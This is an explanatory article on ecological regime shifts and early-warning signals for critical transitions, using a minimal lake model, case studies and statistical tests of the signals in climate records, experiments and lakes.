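# Scheffer and colleagues on catastrophic regime shifts and early-warning signals

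## How gradual change can cause a sudden shift

Marten Scheffer, a Dutch ecologist at Wageningen University, studies abrupt change in lakes, climates and other complex systems. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001), a review in *Nature*, argued that an ecosystem under slowly increasing pressure can look much the same for years while it becomes less able to absorb shocks, and can then switch to a contrasting state that is hard to reverse. A second *Nature* review, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), covered statistical signs that might warn of such a switch. Scheffer's book *Critical Transitions in Nature and Society*, also from 2009, applied the idea to the climate and human societies.

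The core of the 2001 argument dates back almost thirty years, to *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), where the ecologist C. S. Holling built much of it on fisheries. Lake Michigan's trout catch fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years and then collapsed. By the 1950s the trout were close to extinction. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built. Holling thought it mattered little which shock triggered the collapse, because decades of fishing had already weakened the population so much that another shock would have done the same.

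He called the lost capacity resilience, meaning how much change a system can absorb and still persist. He distinguished it from stability, which is how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The spruce budworm, a forest insect whose numbers explode and crash, has little stability but a lot of resilience.

Alternative stable states are states that can each persist under the same outside conditions. Beisner and colleagues (2003) describe two ways ecologists use the term. Some ecologists hold the environment fixed and ask which communities could settle in it. Others ask what happens to an ecosystem when the environment itself changes. Beisner and colleagues trace this second approach to Robert May's 1977 review of how ecological models come to have several equilibria. The 2001 review by Scheffer and colleagues also takes this approach.

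### Smooth, steep and folded responses

Scheffer and colleagues begin with a graph. The horizontal axis shows a control parameter, a slowly changing outside condition such as the inflow of nutrients to a lake. The vertical axis shows a state variable, a quantity that describes the system, such as the turbidity of the water. A curve shows where the system settles for each value of the control parameter.

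The curve of an ecosystem's response to pressure may be smooth, so that each increment of pressure brings a modest response. It may stay flat for a long stretch and then rise sharply near some critical level. Or it may fold back on itself like a stretched S. Over the folded stretch, the same conditions allow two stable states, with an unstable equilibrium between them. That equilibrium marks the border between two basins of attraction, which are the sets of starting points from which the system returns to each stable state. The curve's shape can differ even within one kind of ecosystem. For example, shallow lakes can have a strongly folded response to nutrients, while deeper lakes respond without a fold.

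On a folded curve, a sudden shift can happen in two ways. Conditions may change gradually until the stable state and the unstable one meet and vanish, at a point called a fold bifurcation. The system must then move to a different state, however small the last change was. Alternatively, a storm, fire or epidemic may push the system out of its basin of attraction while both stable states still exist. Gradual change shrinks the basin, so a smaller disturbance is enough to cause this second kind of shift. Scheffer and colleagues follow Holling in calling the size of the basin "resilience", so resilience is the largest disturbance a state can withstand.

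Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) refine this scheme in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*. They call crossing a fold "bifurcation-induced tipping". They divide the other route into noise-induced tipping, where small random fluctuations occasionally carry a system over the border, and shock-induced tipping, where a single large perturbation does. They also describe rate-induced tipping, which the 2001 review lacks. It occurs when conditions change faster than the system can follow and it ends up outside its old basin, although a slower change of the same size would not have tipped it.

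Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, favoured the term "regime shift", also used in oceanography, partly because "stable state" suggests that populations stand still, when real ones always fluctuate. A regime shift is any sharp, lasting change from one kind of behaviour to another, whatever its cause. A critical transition is a regime shift in which change reinforces itself once the system passes a threshold. An index of 100 climatic and biological records from the Pacific jumped to a new level around 1977 and again around 1989. Both jumps were regime shifts, but it is unclear whether they were also critical transitions, since Scheffer and colleagues themselves described the cause as poorly understood.

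### A minimal model

The review contains one equation, which describes how an unwanted property x changes over time:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·x^p / (x^p + h^p)

For a lake, x is the amount of nutrients held in drifting algae, which cloud the water. The term a is nutrient loading from outside, and bx is removal, which grows in proportion to x. The last term is internal recycling, such as phosphorus returning from the sediment, and r is its maximum rate. The fraction in this term is close to zero when x is well below the threshold h, equals one half at h, and approaches one well above it. The exponent p determines how abruptly the fraction rises.

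Without recycling (r = 0), x settles at a/b, so it rises in a straight line with loading. For two stable states to exist, recycling must at some point increase faster with x than removal does, so the steepest slope of the recycling term must exceed b.

Scheffer and colleagues give no parameter values. Setting b = r = h = 1 and p = 8 keeps the arithmetic simple, in arbitrary units that don't describe any particular lake. At a loading of 0.5, x = 1 is an equilibrium, because 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0, but it is unstable. If x starts slightly above 1, recycling outpaces removal and x rises to about 1.45, the turbid state. If x starts slightly below 1, it falls to about 0.50, the clear state. Solving the equation for other loadings gives the following results.

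| Loading a | Clear state | Unstable threshold | Turbid state | Rise in x that tips the clear lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.57 | 0.28 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.63 | 0.11 |

Over this range, x rises by about 0.3, roughly in step with the loading, so someone monitoring only x would see no sign of a jump. Meanwhile, the largest disturbance the clear lake can survive shrinks by 85 percent.

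Near a = 0.66, the clear state and the threshold meet at x ≈ 0.77 and disappear, and x rises to about 1.64. Reducing the loading to 0.65, or even 0.50, does not clear the water, because the turbid state still exists at those loadings. It disappears only when the loading falls below about 0.39, and x then drops from 1.20 to 0.39. This gap between the loadings at which the lake turns turbid and clears again is called hysteresis. A lake that turned turbid at a loading of 0.66 needs a cut of about 40 percent before it clears by itself.

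The fold exists only if the feedback is strong enough. With p = 3 and everything else unchanged, recycling still grows with x, but its steepest slope is about 0.84, less than b, so each loading has a single equilibrium. The lake responds steeply around a = 0.46 and, if the loading changes slowly, recovers along the path by which it deteriorated. The same equation can therefore produce all three response curves. Changes in loading alone cannot cause rate-induced tipping in this model. With the original p, the clear state never lies above x = 0.77 and the threshold never lies below that value, so a lake that starts in the clear state stays in that state's basin however fast the loading rises, provided the loading stops short of 0.66.

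### Plants, fish and turbid water

Shallow lakes are the review's best-documented case. Most pristine shallow lakes have clear water and dense submerged plants, which help keep the water clear. The plants take up nutrients, hold the sediment down and shelter algae-eating water fleas (*Daphnia*) from fish. Once the water becomes too turbid for the plants to get enough light, these effects all disappear together. Fish then keep the water turbid by eating the water fleas and stirring up mud as they search the bottom for food.

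Scheffer and colleagues illustrated hysteresis with Lake Veluwe, a Dutch lake created by land reclamation in 1957 and about 1.5 metres deep on average. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) later analysed its record in detail in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*. Stoneworts, submerged algae that resemble plants, disappeared in the late 1960s and early 1970s at total phosphorus concentrations above 0.20 milligrams per litre. In 1979 phosphorus loading fell from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. Phosphorus and algae in the water soon declined, but the water stayed murky. The stoneworts returned only at concentrations below 0.10 milligrams per litre, starting in the shallowest parts, and the lake was not clear throughout until 1996.

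This is the loop the theory predicts, though the record is messier than the graph. The team had to estimate plant cover in the 1960s from counts of the birds that fed on it, and they acknowledged that field data alone could not establish cause and effect. They also found that the main obstacle to recovery was mud kept in suspension by wind and bottom-feeding bream, which mattered more than the nutrient recycling represented by the last term of the minimal model. The model may therefore give the right shape for Lake Veluwe's response but the wrong mechanism.

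The final clearing also has a rival explanation. *Further improvements in water quality of the Dutch Borderlakes* (Noordhuis, van Zuidam and colleagues, 2015) links it to commercial fishing, which acted as an unintended treatment. The stock of large bream fell from 96 kilograms per hectare in 1993 to 25 in 1996, and summer visibility rose from 0.4 metres to between 0.8 and 1.0. So an outside condition other than phosphorus had also changed sharply, and such a change can cause an abrupt response without a fold.

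The theory explains why removing fish might restore clear water. If the clear state exists at the current nutrient loading, temporarily pushing the lake across the threshold should be enough, and the lake should then stay clear. Scheffer and colleagues call this "shock therapy" and report whole-lake experiments in which it worked, provided nutrient levels were not too high. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* (2008) turns this condition into a rule and advises managers to cut nutrients if the loading clearly exceeds the upper switchpoint, and to consider intervening in the food web if it lies well between the lower and upper switchpoints.

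Reducing fish stocks to clear turbid lakes has had mixed results. According to Scheffer and Carpenter, a turbid English gravel pit became clear and stayed clear long term after a single reduction, but Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands stayed clear for six years and then began to turn turbid again. In Lake Wolderwijd, next to Lake Veluwe, a large removal of bream in the winter of 1990–91 raised average summer visibility from 0.31 to 0.57 metres. Noordhuis and colleagues report that visibility fell again in the following years despite further removals, although stoneworts appeared in the lake for the first time.

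### Reefs and the Sahara

On Caribbean reefs, fishing had reduced the number of fish that graze on algae, while run-off from the land probably added nutrients. The sea urchin *Diadema* multiplied and took over the grazing. When a hurricane damaged the reefs in 1981, the urchins kept the algae in check and the corals began to return. Then a disease killed most of the urchins, and fleshy algae smothered the reefs. Scheffer and Carpenter note that nobody foresaw the change, even though research teams had studied these reefs for decades. The new state plausibly lasts because adult algae are unpalatable and prevent coral larvae from settling. However, the 2001 review lists the events that could turn an algal reef back into a coral one as "unknown", so the return path of the hysteresis loop remains unexplained.

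Until about 5,000 years ago, much of the Sahara had vegetation, lakes and wetlands. Summer sunlight in the northern hemisphere was declining gradually over millennia as the Earth's orbit changed, but dust in a sediment core from off the African coast points to a sudden drying. In climate models, vegetation promotes rainfall and rainfall sustains vegetation, so a slow decline in sunlight could make both collapse together. The evidence for this mechanism is limited to one collapse and models that could explain it.

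### What counts as proof

Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to show that alternative stable states exist. A jump in a record is not enough, because a steep response without a fold also produces one, and statistical methods have little power to tell the two apart in noisy data. A positive feedback is not enough either, because the minimal model with p = 3 contains one yet has a single equilibrium across the whole range of conditions. Scheffer and colleagues put most trust in cases that combine repeated shifts, known feedbacks that maintain each state, and models in which those feedbacks are strong enough to explain the field data.

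Two years later Scheffer and Carpenter reviewed each kind of evidence for alternative stable states. They considered field patterns only suggestive. Among 158 Dutch ditches, for example, the cover of floating plants clusters into two groups, but a clustered driving factor could have the same effect. Experiments provide stronger evidence. When researchers grew a submerged plant and a floating one together under identical conditions, the starting densities determined which prevailed. Experiments can still mislead, because a slow return to the old state can look like a new stable state. Lake Zwemlust, for example, must have seemed stable in its new state for six years. Any system that responds slowly compared with the rate at which its control parameter changes also traces a loop that looks like hysteresis.

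By this standard, shallow lakes are the strongest case in the review because the evidence includes deliberate experiments as well as records and mechanisms. Even for these lakes, later studies have questioned how common critical transitions are. Scheffer and Carpenter also asked who should bear the burden of proof, since wrongly assuming that a lake or a fish stock has only one stable state could lead managers to believe that any damage is easy to undo. That risk is a good reason for caution in managing a lake, but it isn't evidence that the lake has two stable states.

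### Protecting resilience

Because gradual change shrinks the basin, Scheffer and colleagues considered it a mistake to focus on preventing disturbances, as managers often do, or on whatever event came just before a collapse. A hurricane in 1947 wiped out the water plants of Lake Apopka in Florida and probably triggered the collapse of its water quality, but gradual changes in the surrounding farmland had already made the lake vulnerable. Hurricanes, droughts and epidemics are hard to predict or control, and some disturbance helps to maintain diversity. Scheffer and colleagues therefore recommended managing land use, nutrient stocks, soil properties and the biomass of long-lived organisms, which change slowly enough for people to monitor and modify.

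In *Accumulated change courts ecosystem catastrophe*, a University of Wisconsin news release by Devitt (2001), Stephen Carpenter, the lake ecologist who co-wrote the review, gave Lake Mendota as a local example. Over 150 years, farms and suburbs had loaded the lake's mud with phosphorus. A single bout of heavy rain in 1993 then sharply raised nutrient levels. Regulators can't control the rain, but they can limit the phosphorus reaching the lake, although the phosphorus already in the soil and mud will take a long time to decline.

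Holling had concluded from the same reasoning that managing a fishery for a steady maximum yield may reduce its resilience, while the steady catch hides the danger. Either recommendation is difficult to follow because the size of a basin cannot be seen from the state of the system. In 2001 Scheffer and colleagues thought that early-warning signals of a shift were difficult to obtain, but by 2003 Scheffer and Carpenter cited a suggestion that subtle changes in a system's fluctuations might provide one.

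## How slow recovery produces warning signals

Scheffer and colleagues had described early-warning signals as hard to obtain, but eight years later Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues were more hopeful in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. They argued that a system losing resilience begins to fluctuate differently. They called such signals generic, because the change comes from the mathematics of the threshold, depends little on the mechanism behind it, and so should look much the same in a lake, a climate or a brain.

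Much of the theory was older. Wissel had proved in 1984 that in any model built from continuous differential equations, the rate of recovery from small disturbances falls to zero at a threshold. Held and Kleinen (2004), in *Detection of climate system bifurcations by degenerate fingerprinting*, worked out how to estimate this slowing from a time series. Carpenter and Brock (2006), in *Rising variance*, found that fluctuations in a lake model grow before it tips. Van Nes and Scheffer (2007) explained why recovery slows, and at which kinds of threshold, in *Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates*, the appendix to a study of six ecological models.

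### Why recovery slows

Suppose a system changes at a rate f(x) and has an equilibrium x̄, so that f(x̄) = 0. Now push it a small distance y away. Over a short distance any smooth curve is almost straight, so the rate of change is roughly y times the slope of f at the equilibrium:

dy/dt ≈ λy, where λ = f′(x̄)

The solution is y(t) = y(0)·e^(λt), so the disturbance grows if λ is positive and dies away if λ is negative, with a recovery rate of −λ. At a fold, a stable equilibrium with negative λ meets an unstable one with positive λ, so λ must be zero there. Since λ changes continuously, the recovery rate has to decline as the system approaches the fold, which is called critical slowing down.

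In the lake model from the previous section, λ equals the slope of the recycling term minus the removal rate b. If the algae increase a little, removal increases and pulls the lake back, but recycling also increases and cancels part of that pull. Near the fold, recycling cancels almost all of it.

Scheffer and colleagues used an even simpler example, dx/dt = γ(x − x₁)(x − x₂), where γ is a positive constant, x₁ is the stable equilibrium and x₂ is the unstable one above it. The recovery rate is γ(x₂ − x₁), which is proportional to the distance between the equilibria and therefore to the size of the basin. Holling had treated the speed of return as separate from resilience, but near a fold this speed, which is easy to measure, indicates the size of the basin, which can't be observed directly.

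The proportionality is specific to this example, but Scheffer and colleagues report that the recovery rate still falls as the basin shrinks in more realistic models. When the loading rises from 0.50 to 0.65 in the lake model, the largest disturbance the clear state can withstand falls by 78 percent and the recovery rate falls by 63 percent.

The most direct test is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. The disturbance can be small enough not to risk tipping the system.

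### Autocorrelation and variance

Nobody can keep prodding an ocean, but weather disturbs most natural systems all the time. Scheffer and colleagues represent this as one random kick per time step. Let y(n) be the distance from equilibrium at step n, and Δt the length of a step. Then

y(n+1) = α·y(n) + σ·e(n), where α = e^(λΔt)

The term e(n) is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the typical size of a kick. The factor α is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step. It also equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. As λ approaches zero, α approaches 1, because a system that recovers slowly stays close to where it was one step earlier.

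The variance follows from the same equation. Each step multiplies the existing variance V by α² and adds σ², since the new kick is independent of the old state. Once the two effects balance, V = α²V + σ², which gives

V = σ² / (1 − α²)

As α approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the variance grows without limit. Old shocks have not faded when new ones arrive, so their effects accumulate.

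These values are for the clear state of the lake model, with time steps of one unit and kicks of the same strength at every loading.

| Loading a | Recovery rate | Time to halve a disturbance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance (a = 0.50 set to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.7 |
| 0.659 | 0.12 | 5.9 | 0.89 | 4.0 |

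As the loading increases from 0.50 to 0.65, the autocorrelation rises from 0.39 to 0.71 and the variance grows by a factor of 1.7. If the noise acts continuously instead of once per step, the variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate and grows by a factor of 2.7.

Scheffer and colleagues say that slowing typically starts far from the threshold. It does in this lake too, but the early effect is small. At a loading of 0.60, the variance is only about 10 percent higher than at 0.50, which would be hard to notice in a noisy record. Close to any ordinary fold, the recovery rate falls with the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold, so most of the change happens near the threshold.

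Scheffer and colleagues illustrated both signals with a model of a harvested population:

dX/dt = X(1 − X/K) − c·X²/(X² + 1)

X is the population density, K is the density the habitat can support (set to 10), and c is the maximum harvest rate. They compared a harvest rate of 1, far from collapse, with 2.6, close to it. The correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and the standard deviation rose from 0.016 to 0.091. Slowing alone does not explain the increase in standard deviation. With equal noise in both runs, the formula above predicts that this rise in correlation would increase the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.5, but the published increase is nearly sixfold. The example correctly shows that both measures rise near collapse, but it is a poor guide to how strong a signal to expect.

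Held and Kleinen tested autocorrelation as a warning signal in a model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north. They raised carbon dioxide from 280 to 800 parts per million over 50,000 simulated years, until the circulation collapsed. Before the collapse, the circulation's strength changed at an almost steady rate and showed no sign of a threshold. The autocorrelation values were noisy but rose towards 1, and the collapse fell within the error range of a straight line fitted to those values.

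They also derived how much data such an estimate needs. If the system's recovery time is about 500 years, their formula requires roughly 4,000 years of data to estimate the recovery rate to within 50 percent. The required length grows in proportion to the recovery time, so the estimate becomes harder to make as the system approaches the threshold.

### Skewness and flickering

Fluctuations should become lopsided near a fold, because the unstable equilibrium approaches from one side and the system changes slowly around it. The straight-line approximation cannot reproduce this because it treats deviations in both directions alike.

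In the lake model at a loading of 0.50, a lake displaced by 0.05 towards the turbid state returns at a rate of 0.045, and one displaced equally far the other way returns at 0.048. At a loading of 0.65, the rates are 0.010 and 0.024. The lake now stays longer on the turbid side, so its measurements develop a longer tail in that direction, an asymmetry called skewness. Skewness can also increase when stronger disturbances carry the system closer to the border of its basin, even if the border has not moved.

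Flickering means that a system jumps back and forth between two alternative stable states before it shifts permanently. It requires two stable states and noise strong enough to push the system across the border between them, but it does not require slow recovery. At a loading of 0.50, x has to rise by 0.50 to leave the clear state and fall by 0.45 to leave the turbid one. At 0.60, it has to rise by 0.28 to leave the clear state and fall by 0.67 to leave the turbid one. As loading rises, visits to the turbid state therefore become more frequent and last longer, until the lake stays there. Measurements from a flickering system form two clusters, which raises the variance for a different reason than slow recovery does.

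In *Anticipating critical transitions*, Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) match slowing and flickering to different conditions. Under strong noise, a system usually shifts long before it reaches the fold, so slowing is unlikely to be a useful measure. Flickering shows what the other state looks like, whereas slowing only suggests that a shift is becoming more likely. They warn that two clusters in the data can also appear because an unobserved outside condition has two typical values. Flickering also leaves less time to act, since the system has already begun to visit the state people want to avoid.

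### Patterns in space

Spatial data can sometimes make up for a short record. Many systems consist of connected parts, such as patches of habitat that recolonise one another, and each part tends towards the state of its neighbours. Near a transition the parts usually become more alike, so the correlation between them rises. Other spatial signals depend on the system. In models of dry-land vegetation, plant cover changes from a maze pattern to isolated spots as the climate dries, before all the plants suddenly disappear. In some systems, patches no longer have a typical size close to a transition. But where grazers disturb the vegetation locally, patches have no typical size over a wide range of conditions, and that property vanishes near the transition, so its loss is the warning sign. Scheffer and colleagues accepted that no single spatial pattern precedes every transition.

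### Shifts without a warning

The derivation of these "generic" signals assumes that outside conditions change slowly, that the noise is weak and that the system is approaching a point where its equilibrium loses stability. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that many shifts do not fit this description. There is no gradual loss of stability to detect when a rare extreme event pushes a system into another basin while its distance from the fold stays the same, or when a sudden, permanent change in outside conditions moves it with no threshold involved.

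Noise-induced tipping has the same problem, since a lake could keep a constant recovery rate for centuries and then tip after an unlucky run of storms. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, point out that the straight-line approximation fails here because large random swings take the system well away from equilibrium. It also fails for rate-induced tipping, because the system no longer stays near any equilibrium. Hastings and colleagues conclude that existing methods deal almost only with bifurcation-induced tipping under weak noise, and that extending them to other kinds is perhaps the biggest challenge in the field.

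Theory predicts slower recovery before a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to regular cycles. As the system nears this point, the oscillations set off by a small disturbance take longer and longer to fade. A system that already cycles or behaves chaotically can also shift when its own oscillations bring it to the border of its basin of attraction. In 2009 Scheffer and colleagues knew of no explicit work on warnings for that kind of shift, but they suggested that the oscillations might become stretched because the system would spend longer near the border.

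### Signals without a fold

Recovery can also slow when no critical transition is coming. According to van Nes and Scheffer, it slows at every threshold where an equilibrium changes stability, including harmless thresholds, and even where a system merely becomes very sensitive.

The lake model with p = 3 has no fold at any loading, but its recovery still slows. As the loading rises from 0.20 to 0.46, its recovery rate falls from 0.87 to 0.16 and its autocorrelation rises from 0.42 to 0.85, which is higher than the folded lake's 0.71 at a loading of 0.65. Beyond a loading of 0.46, recovery speeds up again. A manager who saw only the rising autocorrelation could not tell this lake from one about to become stuck in a turbid state.

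Scheffer and colleagues also conceded this point. They noted that the signals may be weaker without a fold, but defended them as signs of a broad class of thresholds at which small forces have large effects. That defence is reasonable, but it means a signal cannot establish that hysteresis lies ahead. By 2012 they described slowing as neither universal nor specific to tipping points, since even a drop in temperature can slow a system down.

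Variance depends on σ, the size of the random kicks, as well as on α, so a change in the noise can produce a false warning signal or hide a real one. In the lake, a 23 percent drop in the size of the kicks would cancel the whole increase in variance between loadings of 0.50 and 0.65. Slowing might even reduce the variance, because a sluggish system may fail to follow fluctuations in its surroundings, though Scheffer and colleagues found that models usually show an increase.

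Autocorrelation depends on whether the kicks are independent of one another, but not on their size. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, give a formula for "red" noise, in which each disturbance resembles the last. If the correlation in the noise decays at a rate of 1 per time unit, the lake at a loading of 0.50 has an autocorrelation of 0.75 instead of 0.39, with no change in its recovery rate. A shift towards longer spells of similar weather could therefore look like an approaching fold. Measurement errors lower the autocorrelation, which is one reason Scheffer and colleagues advised reading trends rather than absolute values.

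### Systems with many variables

The minimal model has one state variable, but a real lake has fish, plants, mud and several kinds of algae. When such a system nears a fold, one combination of variables, called the critical mode, loses its stability. A measurement gives a clear warning only if it largely reflects that combination.

Held and Kleinen tracked the pattern of Atlantic salinity that fluctuated most, because they expected the critical mode, the pattern that recovers most slowly, to dominate the fluctuations near the threshold. Hastings and colleagues describe a harder case, in which one system drives another and only the driven system is about to tip, so measurements of the driving system contain no warning.

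Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen worked out how late a signal can appear when a measurement mixes the critical mode with stable, unrelated fluctuations. The critical part of the variance grows without limit and the other part stays constant, so the signal eventually emerges unless the measurement misses the critical mode entirely. However, it may emerge too late. Suppose that at a loading of 0.50, unrelated fluctuations contribute nine times as much variance to a measurement as the lake model does. By 0.65, the lake's own variance has grown by 69 percent, but the total has grown by only 7 percent. The total does not rise 50 percent above its value at 0.50 until the loading is within 0.1 percent of the fold.

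Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that in a system with inertia, such as a mass on a spring, the variance of the position grows without limit near the fold while the variance of the velocity stays constant, so the warning signal appears only in the position. They conclude that the absence of a signal is not evidence that a system is safe.

### Estimating the time of a shift

Scheffer and colleagues did not claim that the signals could predict when a transition would happen. Disturbances often tip a system well before it reaches the fold, and results depend on how the analyst removes slow trends from the data. The researchers also left open whether a signal would come early enough to act on.

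Later researchers have still tried to estimate when a shift will happen. If conditions change steadily, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line near a fold, so researchers can extend the line to zero to estimate the date. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) list what a skilful prediction needs. Conditions must change much more slowly than the system responds, the noise must be weak, and the estimate of stability must be reliable. The analyst must also know how far into the future the trend will continue, which a close fit to past data does not establish. For example, the pressure on the system may level off, or the system may still be too far from the fold for the straight line to apply.

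The second kind of error can be large in the lake model. Someone who measured the recovery rate perfectly at loadings of 0.50 and 0.60 and extended the line would expect the clear state to last until 0.75, but it disappears at 0.66. Measurements at 0.60 and 0.65 give a much better estimate of 0.665, though by then the loading is already within 2 percent of the fold.

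## How well the signals work in real data

The model lake has a known equation and can supply unlimited data, but real records are short and uneven. They also contain trends and seasonal cycles that can look like slow recovery or hide it. Researchers therefore needed methods to extract the signals and to test whether they could have arisen by chance.

### The usual procedure

In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008), Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues set out a procedure for analysing ancient climate records. Later studies have adapted this procedure, and Dakos's doctoral thesis, *Expecting the Unexpected* (2011), describes it in full. The team used only the part of each record before the shift, because the jump would raise the autocorrelation. They interpolated between measurements to space them evenly, then subtracted a smooth curve fitted to the series,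 which left the fluctuations around the trend. They then moved a window half as long as the series along these fluctuations and estimated the lag-1 autocorrelation at each position. Other researchers track the variance in the same way.

Kendall's tau then measures how consistently the estimates rise over time. It is the share of pairs that rise from the earlier estimate to the later one, minus the share that fall. A tau of 1 means every estimate is higher than all earlier ones, 0 means as many pairs fall as rise, and 0.8 means 90 percent of pairs rise.

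A high tau can still be due to chance. Neighbouring windows share almost all their data, so one unusual stretch shifts many estimates in a row, and even a stable system can produce a long rise in the estimates. Dakos and colleagues therefore compared each record with 1,000 artificial series. They made these by shuffling the fluctuations, generating series with the same mix of fast and slow swings, or simulating a stable process with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation. The share of artificial series with a tau at least as high as the real record's shows how often chance would produce such a trend.

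Artificial series are a substitute for records from similar systems that did not shift, but only those records can show how often the signals give false alarms in real systems.

### Windows and filters

The window length is a compromise, as Ditlevsen and Johnsen explain in *Tipping points* (2010). A short window gives uncertain estimates, while a long one blends periods in which the system behaved differently. In the lake model, the autocorrelation rises from 0.39 to 0.71 as the loading increases from 0.50 to 0.65. An autocorrelation α estimated from n measurements has a standard error of roughly √((1 − α²)/n). With 200 measurements at each loading, the rise is about four times the standard error of the difference and would be easy to detect. With 50 measurements it is about twice the standard error, and with eight it is smaller than the standard error.

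The filter that removes the trend matters as much. If the smooth curve is too stiff, part of the trend stays in the data and makes neighbouring values more alike. At a loading of 0.50, a leftover trend with as much variance as the lake's own fluctuations would raise the measured autocorrelation from 0.39 to about 0.70, almost the value at a loading of 0.65. If the curve is too flexible, it removes the slow swings that produce the signal.

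Dakos and colleagues varied both settings for their three longest records and found that the rise persisted. They could also have obtained stronger trends by choosing settings to suit each record, so a less careful analyst could easily exaggerate a signal. In *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (2012), Lenton, Livina and colleagues tried different settings on three records from the end of the last ice age. They found robust signs of slowing before the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold period that ended about 11,700 years ago, but less clear signs before the other two shifts.

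### Ancient climate shifts

Dakos and colleagues examined eight abrupt climate shifts and found rising autocorrelation before all of them, with tau between 0.17 and 0.83. Tau was 0.83 before ice caps formed at the end of "greenhouse Earth" about 34 million years ago, 0.80 before the end of the last glaciation, and 0.69 before the end of the Younger Dryas. Each of these three records had more than 450 data points, and the artificial series rarely matched their trends. The other five records had far fewer points, and Dakos and colleagues accepted that about half of the eight trends could be due to chance.

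The record of the Sahara's drying had only about 30 data points before the shift, spaced almost a century apart, and its estimated autocorrelation was negative. Slow recovery can't produce a negative value, because the formula for the autocorrelation, e^(λΔt), is always positive.

The team then used Fisher's method to calculate the probability of the whole set of results if chance were the only cause, and found that it was below 0.003. It is therefore unlikely that all eight trends are accidents, but three strong results could produce such a low figure on their own.

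Ditlevsen and Johnsen objected that Dakos and colleagues had relied on autocorrelation alone. They argued that slower recovery should also raise the variance, so a rise in only one of the two doesn't count as evidence. They looked for both in a detailed Greenland ice core before the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, a series of abrupt warmings during the last ice age, but found no significant rise before any of them and concluded that noise had caused the warmings. The data don't establish that conclusion, because a measurement can miss the part of a system that is losing stability. *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record* later reported signals before some of the warmings and tested them against 17 dates picked at random from the record.

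### Experiments and lake sediments

In an experiment, researchers can choose systems before knowing their outcomes and leave some undisturbed for comparison. John Drake and Blaine Griffen did this in 2010 with laboratory populations of *Daphnia*, gradually reducing the food of some and keeping conditions constant for others. Signs of slowing appeared in the deteriorating populations as early as eight generations before the tipping point. In *Foreseeing tipping points*, Scheffer (2010) described the study as experimental support for generic indicators.

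Carpenter and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the warning signals on a whole lake. Over three years they gradually added top predators to destabilise its food web and monitored an adjacent lake as a reference. Signals appeared in the first lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing, but the food web was already reorganising by then, so a manager would not necessarily have had a year's notice before the change began. The experiment involved only one pair of lakes.

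*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, a conference abstract, describes a similar comparison covering six lake-years (a lake-year is one lake observed for one year). Blooms developed in five of them. In all but one instance, at least one indicator gave a warning 1 to 61 days before the peak. Only one lake-year passed without a bloom, so these data can't provide a reliable false-alarm rate.

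Sediments provide a longer record, and in 2012 Rong Wang and colleagues described flickering in those from Lake Erhai in China. Variance rose while autocorrelation and skewness fell, starting 10 to 30 years before the lake shifted to a nutrient-rich, algae-dominated state. Flickering can lower autocorrelation, whereas slow recovery raises it. Analysts therefore have to decide in advance which mechanism to expect, because otherwise either a rise or a fall could count as a warning.

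### Records chosen because they ended in a shift

Researchers usually choose historical records to study because those records ended in a shift. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, explained why this is a problem. A prosecutor commits the fallacy by arguing that a defendant is probably guilty because the evidence would be unlikely if the defendant were innocent. Similarly, even if most systems that collapsed showed a signal beforehand, most systems that show a signal may not collapse.

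Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that could collapse only by chance and selected the 266 simulations in which they did. The indicators tended to rise before the collapse, although no fold bifurcation was approaching. A population needs an unlucky series of shocks in the same direction to leave its basin of attraction. Such a series looks like slow recovery, and anyone who selects only collapses also selects for these series.

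Drake and Griffen's experiment avoids this bias because they did not choose their populations by outcome. The artificial series that Dakos and colleagues used do not remove it, because they represent typical stable series, and a series that ends in a chance collapse is not typical.

False alarms can have causes other than selection. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals without undergoing critical transitions. Transitions can also go undetected. Boettiger (2012), in a post on his website titled *prosecutors fallacy*, cited work by Perretti and Munch in which detection failed at commonly observed noise levels.

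### Lakes under routine monitoring

Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, tested the signals on the kind of data lake managers collect. They chose five well-studied lakes that had shifted abruptly, including Lake Veluwe and Lake Zwemlust, and took 16 time series leading up to a shift. For each series they calculated autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations.

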